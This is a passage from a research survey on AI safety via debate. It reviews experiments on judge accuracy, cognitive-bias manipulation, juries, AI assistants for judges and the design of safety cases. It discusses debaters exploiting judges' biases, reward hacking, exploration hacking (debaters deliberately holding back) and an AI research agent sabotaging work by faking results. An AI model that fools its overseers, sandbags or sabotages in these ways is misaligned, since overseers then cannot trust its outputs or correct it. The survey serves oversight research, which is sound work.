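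### Can rhetoric move the verdict?

The debaters in these studies tried to win, but nobody made them exploit particular human weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) made their debaters do so. They had AI debaters argue about who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges, 369 people recruited online, read one debate each and never saw the story. Every debate had six turns, in which each side set out the facts, made its accusation and replied to the other.

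For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a trick:

- keeping later arguments tied to the facts it had presented first (anchoring)
- using more words and detail than it needed
- using technical or legal jargon
- using a logical fallacy, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible

They gave each trick to the truthful side in some versions and to the lying side in others, keeping the facts of the case the same. Before showing a version to people, they tested it on six AI models and kept it only if it moved at least one model towards the side with the trick and none away from that side.

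On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The screening favoured tricks that work, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But debaters trained against human judges could find much better tricks than these four.

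Only 30% of people who read a manipulated debate correctly named the side using a trick. Those who did sided with it less often than the others (48% against 63%), but were no better at finding the culprit. Nearly half of the people who read a debate without manipulation also reported some bias, so suspicion alone was a poor way to detect it. Experience of judging or taking part in debates didn't help either, and judges who were very confident were right less than half the time.

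Speaking order appeared to matter more than any trick. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, which 72 people judged, the figures were 75% and 32%.

However, each story had a fixed speaking order. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so an apparent effect of order could really be a difference between stories. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the truth came first, and 51% and 29% in the others. The six AI models showed no such pattern, which hints that order did matter for people. On the plain debates, the models gave 5 correct verdicts out of 12 when the truth came first and 8 out of 12 when it came second. Testing each story in both orders would separate the effect of order from differences between stories.

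Judges' accuracy may also depend on what they pay attention to. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One guest wears a suit with large pockets, and another wears pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet. Among judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence such as the dents, 85% found the thief, compared with 25% of those who gave other reasons, such as the pockets. In the easiest story, though, judges who cited physical evidence did no better than the others.

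### Better judgment or steerable judgment?

These experiments can be read as evidence that debate improves human judgment or that a skilled debater can steer people regardless of the truth. Both readings can be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Michael, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues compared debate with consultancy or with the judge's first opinion. Liu and colleagues compared one version of a debate with another and did not test judges without a debate, so their judges might have done even worse with a single one-sided argument.

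The judges' overall accuracy in their study is more worrying than the shift of 8.6 points. Both sides used the tricks equally often, so the effects largely cancelled out, and judges were right about 52% of the time with the tricks and 51% without. Even in the plain debates, being right gave a debater no overall advantage.

The researchers had made the task hard, though. They chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the full story most often believed guilty, and regenerated debates until both sides scored at least 27 out of 30 for quality. With only four stories, one very misleading case can also lower the average a lot.

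The cancelling out also suggests checking trained debaters for tricks that help a liar more than an honest debater. Under optimal play, both sides would use every trick that works on the judge. A trick that helps both equally makes verdicts noisier without favoring lies, but a false dilemma, for instance, is more useful to someone who has no good evidence.

The first reading is better supported when the judge can check something, and the second when the judge can't. Judges still usually do better with a debate than when they hear only one side, but outside the hidden-story experiments there is little evidence that the correct side wins reliably.

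### What could the judges check?

The studies differ a great deal in how often people were right after a debate. The differences follow roughly what the judge could verify:

| Experiment | What the judge could check | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Genuine quotations from the hidden story | 84% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Quotations, and the story for a few minutes | 78% to 83% |
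| Carro and colleagues, all 324 people | Only what they already knew | 59% |
| Liu and colleagues | Only whether each side's account made sense | 52% |

One of Carro and colleagues' debates was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for research into them. One debater said that Concorde was already a working aircraft. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can decide this at once, but one who hasn't has almost nothing to check, as in the coin toss described earlier, so skill in reasoning will not help much.

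Experiments that hide a text from the judge may overstate how well debate works. The judge starts with no knowledge of the text and no opinion, so a debate has plenty of room to improve the judge's accuracy. The answer is in a text of limited length, and the honest debater can prove what it contains. Many questions about medicine, policy or the safety of an AI model have no such text. Hiding a text also limits only what the judge knows, so the judge can still reason roughly as well as the debaters.

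The quotations explain only part of debate's advantage over consultancy. Human consultants revealed more of the story than human debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet judges did worse with consultants. A lying consultant could leave out the crucial passage, which happened in about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong. In a debate, the opponent could supply it. So part of the benefit came from having an opponent, as the theory predicts, but the opponent needed solid evidence to show the judge.

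### Has anyone varied the length of debates with human judges?

Whether people are above the threshold depends on what happens to their accuracy as debates get longer. A rise from 48.5% to 58.6% after three turns a side would fit both a judge whose accuracy keeps rising to 100% and one whose accuracy never passes 60%. Even accuracy of 84% after two or three rounds could be still rising or close to its limit.

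Among these experiments, only the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues compared debates of different lengths with the same human judges, and the second round made no difference. This is weak evidence against convergence because there were only 16 judges, they could also read part of the story, and the debates never went beyond a single rebuttal.

In Michael and colleagues' study, debates varied in length because judges could stop when they liked. Comparing the short debates with the long ones would be misleading, since judges probably stop early when the answer seems obvious and continue when they are confused. For example, in the chats that Recchia and colleagues analysed, people who sent more messages were wrong more often, but this doesn't mean that the extra messages caused the mistakes. Still, the verdicts that judges reached too early suggest that one more round would sometimes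 have helped. Carro and colleagues fixed the length at three turns a side, as did Liu and colleagues.

These experiments also didn't use debaters trained by reinforcement learning to beat human judges. Michael and colleagues' debaters competed for places on a leaderboard and may have missed dishonest strategies that training would find. The judges' 84% accuracy could therefore be higher than it would be under optimal play. It could also be lower, because the honest debaters overlooked evidence in nearly half of the debates that judges got wrong.

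## Can training, juries or AI assistance make people better judges?

If people fall short of the threshold when they judge alone, developers can still change who judges and under what conditions. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested letting several people vote, finding the better judges, improving the instructions, training the judges, and not using debate for questions that people judge badly. In 2019, Irving and Askell also suggested limiting what the debaters may say, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Researchers have since tested some of these ideas and also given human raters AI assistants.

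### The search for "superjudges"

Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges", as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project did with "superforecasters". These were amateurs who predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals. They stayed accurate for years, so they weren't just lucky. Their skill came from particular methods and improved with practice and teamwork. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still measurable one to two years later.

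To measure a judge's skill, researchers would need a large set of questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. A short test can't separate skill from luck, as the two perfect records in Michael and colleagues' study showed. But over 100 debates, a judge whose real accuracy is 84% would get 95 or more right less than once in a thousand tries. The researchers would then have to repeat the test in other fields, because a good judge of physics debates may be a poor judge of legal ones.

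It also matters whether a judge rejects a bad argument for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. For most of the flawed solutions, experts marked where the error is or described it. Some items contain an argument that correctly calls a program wrong but misidentifies the bug. A judge who accepts such an argument is right about the program but would still fail a test of judging arguments. So far, researchers have mainly used the collection to test AI models.

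Cheaper ways of picking judges are less certain to work. Irving and colleagues cite psychological research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who would resist belief bias. Developers could also favour judges who usually agree with the majority, but that would select people who share the majority's mistakes.

The comparison with forecasting is also limited, because world events don't adapt to the forecaster. Even if a superjudge had only one rare blind spot, trained debaters would seek it out.

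### Practice and instructions

The clearest evidence about practice comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to research whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time in the first round, and workers from the same pool, by then more practised, were right 82.7% of the time in a later round. Some of this rise may reflect who chose to come back. The evidence for debates is less encouraging, since people with experience of judging or debating did no better than others on Liu and colleagues' detective stories.

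Instructing judges is easier than training them. Irving and colleagues mention a finding that people score higher on science tests when instructed to say what is known instead of what they believe. They also want judges to punish debaters whose opponents catch them being misleading, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. Michael and colleagues expect this rule to become more useful as debaters improve. With weaker debaters, judges may wrongly punish the honest side because it made a mistake or because a liar convinced them that it lied.

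Instructions can also shift the burden of proof. For the mathematics debates in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers told the AI judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it. With the second rule, the judge doesn't have to guess whether a cited theorem exists. But these instructions were not enough by themselves, because Alice still learned to fool the judge when she had no opponent.

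Restricting the debaters might work better than warning the judge, as it did when Bob's critiques had word limits. Irving and Askell suggest allowing only calm, factual statements, but admit that people might judge more accurately when debates are emotional. Irving and colleagues cite one study in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias.

### What a majority vote can fix

By Condorcet's jury theorem, even a panel of three can do better than one person. If each judge is independently right 60% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

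0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%.

If each is right 40% of the time, it is only 35.2%.

Real judges are not fully independent, because people tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 60%, as before. A majority vote among three of them is right 97.2% of the time on the easy half and 21.6% on the hard half, or 59.4% overall, which is slightly worse than one judge. As the panel grows, its accuracy falls towards 50%, because it gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong. Trained debaters would also try to steer each dispute towards the hard questions.

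The fact-checking data show how large this effect can be. Jain and colleagues collected about 5.5 ratings per sentence, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals. If five independent raters were each right 75.1% of the time, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, so voting produced only about a third of the improvement expected from the theorem.

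### Panels that have watched a debate

The main evidence on human panels in debate comes from Carro and colleagues, who grouped the verdicts of people who had judged alone and counted the votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it.

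These were the largest gains in the study, but most of the improvement came from the debate. Individual judges in the same pool were already right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so voting added about 1 percentage point and weighted voting about 4. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy should be right 66.7% of the time. The percentages fit a total of 72 groups, which would mean that only two more groups got the right answer with weighted voting than with simple voting.

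Voting also lowered the starting point. Individual judges were right about 47% of the time before the debate, and voting lowers accuracy when the voters are wrong more often than right. The rise from 43.1% therefore makes the individual judges' improvement look larger than it was.

Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, two to four people who had read the debate talked it over for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after. In another, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

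The researchers also built panels of three and seven AI judges and told each judge what to believe about the general topic. Seven judges did no better than three under any voting or discussion rule. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's side during discussion, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). Requiring a unanimous verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

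Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, the minority judges who changed their votes were more often the ones who had been wrong. The researchers had also given the judges in mixed panels different demographic descriptions, so the improvement could have come from either these or the variety of models.

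### Would a diverse jury be harder to hack?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce this risk. But if the jurors share a bias, a majority vote will preserve the error no matter how large the jury is.

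The game trees discussed earlier show how much a diverse jury could help. Suppose each juror would rule wrongly at 10% of the end points, and the jurors' errors are independent. A majority of three is then wrong at 2.8% of the end points and a majority of nine at 0.09%, so a debater has far fewer false claims to exploit. But the error rate for nine jurors is only just below the 0.1% that can defeat the honest side in a twenty-move debate, even when every line favours that side.

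Carro and colleagues' results are consistent with the warning about shared bias. Adding copies of the same model didn't help, and only diverse panels gained from discussion. The results are much weaker evidence that juries prevent judge hacking. The debaters argued for assigned statements and never trained against a jury, so the experiment measured average performance, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata think the worst claims a debater could reach are crucial. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting in diverse AI panels, the most direct version of the proposal.

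Real diversity may be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues warn that human researchers share biases and that AI agents share weights, training methods and data, so errors that look independent may not be. Juries also leave weaknesses other than bias untouched. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgment, limited attention and a lack of the expertise needed to check an answer. Nine jurors who know nothing about a subject can't supply the missing expertise, and their verdict takes nine times as much human time as one judge's.

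### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Developers could also discard verdicts that the judge is unsure of. Carro and colleagues found that human verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts. Only 27.6% of verdicts, or about 60, met this threshold, so the true accuracy of these verdicts could be ten points higher or lower.

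Discarding the less confident verdicts is acceptable if leaving a question unanswered does no harm. Irving and Askell think this is usually the case, because an AI system can wait or ask for more human deliberation. But confidence isn't always a sign of accuracy. The judges of Liu and colleagues' detective stories, for example, were overconfident. If training counts only confident verdicts, debaters will also have a reason to make judges confident. UK AISI still lists how to weight human feedback by confidence as an open problem.

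### Giving the judge an AI assistant

An AI assistant can do some of the checking that a person lacks the time or knowledge to do. But Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the fact-checking project, Sophie Bridgers explained why average accuracy can hide this problem. An assistant that helps people when it is right and misleads them when it is wrong will still raise the average if it is right often enough. Jain and colleagues therefore compared several versions of their assistant on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It was right on 60.5% of them, a lower rate than people achieved working alone.

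| What the worker saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) | No significant change (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
| Evidence, reasoning and the assistant's verdict | Most accurate (86%) | Less accurate than without help |
| Two cases for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate | No significant change | No significant change |

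Only the version that gave evidence without a verdict made workers more accurate overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The one-round debate didn't help, possibly because workers ignored it. Once workers had practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and the version that added a verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate.

Suggestions about what to check are useful only if they point people towards the right answer. Freelancers in a study by Recchia and colleagues got no benefit from GPT-4's research suggestions. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the twelve problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought that only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

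A debate critic can give a judge better help. In one programming example from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, an AI judge without a critic accepted a wrong program after trying the sample inputs and one trivial case. When a critic claimed that the program would fail in a specific way, the judge worked through the claim, built a new test case and rejected the program. But the judge has to be able to run such a check. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal attribute debate's success in their experiments to judges above a minimum level of capability, although they tested only five pairs of models.

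If people accept an AI assistant's verdicts, the assistant is the real judge, and the question becomes whether it is reliable rather than whether they are. People depend on the assistant less if it supplies quotations or test cases that they can verify. But they still depend on it to find the relevant evidence, and it can mislead them without saying anything false by leaving out the crucial passage.

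People and AI can also divide the work. Jain and colleagues used the AI's rating when it was confident and a majority vote of people when it wasn't. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, and giving the people quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%. The method worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and because people and the AI often made different mistakes. But nobody had trained the model that wrote the sentences to fool this team. Training debaters against a person with an assistant would favor claims that fool both, and these would be easier to find if the assistant were a copy of the debaters' model.

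## What evidence would settle the two questions?

A proof could settle whether a judge threshold exists for some class of questions, but only experiments can show whether people are above it. The most relevant theorems assume that people's judgments are correct, or wrong on only a small share of questions. The most relevant experiment with trained debaters is the weakened-judge test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which compared two judges and at most three statements.

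### The theorem to prove

A theorem that established a threshold would need four parts:

1. a class of questions that researchers can recognise, such as those with several independent arguments for the true answer
2. a model of the judge's mistakes that real people could satisfy, with a number s for judge strength
3. debaters with no more computing power than trained AI systems have
4. a proof that the share of correct verdicts tends to 1 with debate length for every judge above some s*, and for no judge below it

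The hardest part is modeling judges' mistakes. If mistakes are independent, the game trees discussed earlier have an exact threshold, but people's mistakes cluster around shared misconceptions. A model that only limits the number of mistakes is more realistic, but it allows a few badly placed mistakes to defeat the honest side. A useful assumption might lie in between, for instance that no single misconception makes people reject more than a fixed share of the arguments for a true claim. Researchers could test this by giving people ten separate arguments for a known truth and recording which ones each person rejects. Based on their own theorem, Li and colleagues also think that better debate protocols will require theorists to stop treating human judgment as a black box, as all earlier theory has done.

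The theorem should also establish how fast accuracy rises and how large an advantage honesty has. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that a positive advantage is not enough for training. If Bob picks at random among 20 sub-claims at each of four levels, honesty may have an advantage of only 1 in 160,000, and detecting it would take a comparable number of training debates.

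### What would refute it

A theorist could refute the threshold for a class of questions by showing that, for every imperfect judge, some dishonest debater can keep accuracy below a fixed level however long the debate gets. The game tree with only one sound line of argument already has this property if debaters can predict the judge's mistakes, but it is an artificial example. A convincing refutation would show that real questions, such as medical ones, have the same structure and that people's mistakes on them are predictable.

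A stronger judge who fails where a weaker one succeeds would also be a counterexample. Suppose Carol can't follow statistics and ignores them. Dan judges most arguments better than Carol, but he knows just enough statistics to be impressed by a correlation, not to ask what else could explain it. A liar with misleading figures can fool Dan but not Carol. This would show that s is the wrong scale, and researchers might repair the conjecture by measuring statistical skill separately.

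### Choosing the questions

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list criteria for the questions in a debate experiment. Seven are more or less necessary:

| Criterion | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Researchers know the true answer | Nobody can tell whether the verdict was right |
| False answers are plausible | The honest side wins whatever the judge's ability |
| Debaters know more than the judge | The judge could simply answer the question |
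| A full argument is longer than the debate allows | One debater can prove the answer alone, so the test says little about debate |
| The judge can check some facts | The judge has to guess |
| Liars have no "tells" | The honest side wins because people lie slowly or awkwardly, which an AI might not |
| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Chance could explain the result |

They would also like realistic tasks and, in some experiments, questions that trigger a known bias. One example builds on a study that sent employers about 5,000 résumés under names that sounded either white or African American, and found that the name affected how often employers replied. A debate version could test whether a few steps of argument make judges less biased. Researchers could measure this without knowing whom to hire, because they know the name shouldn't matter.

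The criteria are hard to meet together, because questions with known answers are often too easy, and experts who know enough to debate a hard question may be poor liars. Irving and Askell held one trial debate about how fast a quantum computer could solve a famous logic problem. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest one quoted a rule that probabilities must add up to 1, which the liar's method broke. Every judge picked the honest side, but the question has no proven answer, so the answer counted as correct was the one both experts believed.

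Questions about hidden stories meet most of the criteria, but one quotation sometimes settles them. This may be why extra rounds made so little difference in those experiments. A test of debate length needs questions that a short debate can't settle.

### A grid of judges and debate lengths

The most direct experiment would vary judge strength and debate length separately, for example with four judges of different strengths and debates of 2, 4, 8 and 16 statements. Researchers would train new debaters for each of the 16 combinations, because the lies that work best depend on both the judge and the length of the debate. They would then test the debaters on new questions, with the same word limit for every statement, and let the honest side speak last in half of the debates.

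The numbers below are invented. They show the percentage of correct verdicts under three of the possibilities described at the start.

| Pattern | Judge | 2 statements | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | 1 (weakest) | 60 | 55 | 44 | 25 |
| | 2 | 70 | 67 | 60 | 44 |
| | 3 | 80 | 86 | 94 | 99 |
| | 4 (strongest) | 90 | 95 | 99 | 99.9 |
| Wide intermediate region | 1 | 60 | 62 | 63 | 63 |
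| | 2 | 70 | 75 | 77 | 77 |
| | 3 | 80 | 86 | 88 | 88 |
| | 4 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| No threshold | 1 | 60 | 57 | 53 | 50 |
| | 2 | 70 | 66 | 60 | 53 |
| | 3 | 80 | 77 | 71 | 62 |
| | 4 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 75 |

If there is a sharp threshold s*, the scores of judges 2 and 3 diverge as debates get longer, so s* lies between the two judges' abilities. If there is a wide intermediate region, longer debates raise judge 3's score, but only to 88%. If there is no threshold, a better judge only delays the decline. We can't distinguish these patterns using short debates, because all three look the same at two statements, and judge 3's score at four statements is the same in the first two.

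At eight statements, researchers would have to distinguish 94% from 88%. They would need about 350 verdicts per combination, or 5,600 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the threshold varies between kinds of question, they would need 5,600 for each kind. For comparison, Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge one debate or consultancy each.

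Only the row for people bears on whether they are above the threshold, but it is the most expensive to fill in. Training the debaters takes far more verdicts than testing them, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it for most debates. Real people would then judge the final test. But if the model lacks a human weakness, the debaters never learn to exploit it, and people will seem to be better judges than they are.

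The design should include a control that rewards models using the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts. Wang's experiment, which used judges but no opposing debater, shows why. The smaller of its two models, with 0.5 billion parameters, made no detectable progress on new problems even when the correct answers determined its reward, so its lack of progress under AI judges is weak evidence about the judges. The larger model gained 5.4 percentage points with the correct answers.

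Experiments should also vary the debaters' ability, to separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of its lead over the debaters. In one of Wang's comparisons, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the model it judged than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over the model it judged. The smaller judge was still fooled 3.5 times sooner, which suggests that a large lead doesn't make up for low ability in the judge.

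### Does the judge's opinion still swing?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed an easier test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The judge is asked for an opinion after different statements in the debate. If the judge still switches sides after each new statement at the end, debate isn't working.

A judge's opinion should change somewhat during a debate, but probability theory limits how much. If a judge starts at 50% and always gives accurate probabilities for what they have heard so far, the squares of their changes in opinion add up to at most 0.25 per debate, averaged over many debates. A judge who moves from 50% to 80%, down to 30%, back to 80% and down to 30% has a total of 0.84. That can happen once by chance, but a judge who averages 0.84 overreacts to the latest speaker.

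People who have stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it, so researchers could instead show different people transcripts that stop at different points. They could also give the losing side one more statement and see whether the verdict changes.

This test can show only that a debate has failed. A judge can pass it and still be wrong, because an opinion also settles when the judge believed the falsehood all along or when the honest side can't find the flaw in the other side's argument.

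### Measuring the judge before the debate

Researchers also need to measure the strength of the judges in the grid separately from the verdicts they give there. If researchers ranked judges by their accuracy after debate, the strongest judges would have the most accurate verdicts by definition.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, offers one measure. Let H be the share of sound arguments the judge accepts and F the share of unsound ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

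d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well the judge tells them apart, and

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2 measures how strict the judge is.

A judge who accepts 84% of sound arguments and 16% of unsound ones has a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0. A judge who accepts 98% and 50% has almost the same d′ (2.1), but a c of −1.0. Stricter instructions might fix the second judge's greater tendency to trust unsound arguments, but they wouldn't help a judge with a d′ of 0, who can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

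*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies both measures to 14 AI judges. When a wrong answer came with an ordinary, plausible explanation, judges rejected it 12.7 percentage points less often on average. Deliberate persuasion had about the same effect. Judges also accepted more than a third of the answers they had earlier called definitely incorrect, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty. A judge's score on answers without explanations can therefore overstate how well it will judge answers that someone argues for.

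Researchers can also use the annotated solutions collected by Recchia and colleagues to test whether judges find the actual error. On the medical questions, a single clinician identified the error in 34% of flawed solutions and the best AI model in 80%. The hardest items were arguments with the right verdict on a program but a wrong reason for it. Human experts correctly explained the flaw in 26% of these arguments and the best model in 40%. The experts often disagreed with each other, which suggests that some items are ambiguous. Researchers could also use the annotations to check whether a critic wins a debate by naming the real flaw or by inventing one.

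Testing a judge before training only partly predicts how gullible it will be afterwards. Wang measured each judge by the chance that it rated a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Judges with higher scores usually ended up less gullible (a rank correlation of −0.69). But two judges that used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model both scored about 0.70 and ended at 0.80 and 0.98 on Wang's gullibility scale, where 1 means accepting every wrong answer. Researchers should therefore test judges again after training, on the arguments the trained debaters use.

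### What experiments can't rule out

No finite experiment can prove what happens as debates grow arbitrarily long. A judge whose accuracy rises from 80% to 99% over 16 statements might level off at 99.5% or become less accurate after a hundred statements. Extrapolation would be more reasonable if the error rate halved each time the debate doubled in length and a theorem predicted this.

A judge may also look better than it is because the debaters lie badly. Irving and Askell worry that human debaters will do so because they dislike lying or lack practice. AI debaters may miss the best lies, or they may avoid strategies that training would otherwise reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly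 drops, it probably wasn't holding back. They admit that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

Irving and Askell think a negative result may be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expect alignment to get harder as AI improves. A single debater that wins by lying can show that a judge is vulnerable, but only if the honest opponent was equally well trained.

The hardest problem is that results from questions with known answers may not carry over to questions without them. Buhl and colleagues note that researchers can compare human judgments with the truth in mathematics, but elsewhere can only look for biases they already know about. As a partial check, researchers could measure judges' accuracy in several fields, use the results to predict their accuracy in another, and then test the prediction. They could also hold debates about the outcomes of experiments that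 are still running and later compare the judgments with the results. Irving and Askell hope that comparisons between debate formats will carry over better than absolute figures, so that a format that beats another on easy questions also beats it on hard ones.

### How reliable must the judge be?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre, which developers reset after each run of perhaps 12 hours. They want to rule out sabotage, such as faked results. Their argument rests on four claims:

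1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
2. With such play, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps its error rate below a limit, ε.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Evidence about judges supports the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out in training, so trial debates would have to show that people's systematic errors are rare enough. They don't say how rare that is, and expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

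The required error rate depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run has 1,000 actions and sabotage takes five bad ones. An error rate of 1% allows about ten bad actions per run, which is too many. At 0.1%, the average is one, and if errors are independent, five or more occur in about 0.4% of runs. But the agent might not err at random, and with the same average it could take no bad actions for 99 runs and 100 in the next. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every error and require that separate runs can't coordinate. Their argument doesn't cover uses in which a single error could be catastrophic.

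So debate could be safe enough for some uses without converging on the truth. The error rate also applies to the agent's answers, which can be more accurate than the judge's verdicts. Still, 99.9% is far above the 84% that people achieved in the most favourable experiment with hidden stories.

Repeating debates can help close the gap. In the sketch, developers use a research paper from the data centre only if it passes several debates in a row. If each debate independently passes a false paper 10% of the time, 0.1% of false papers will pass three debates. But if the judge makes the same error about a false paper each time, that paper will pass all three.
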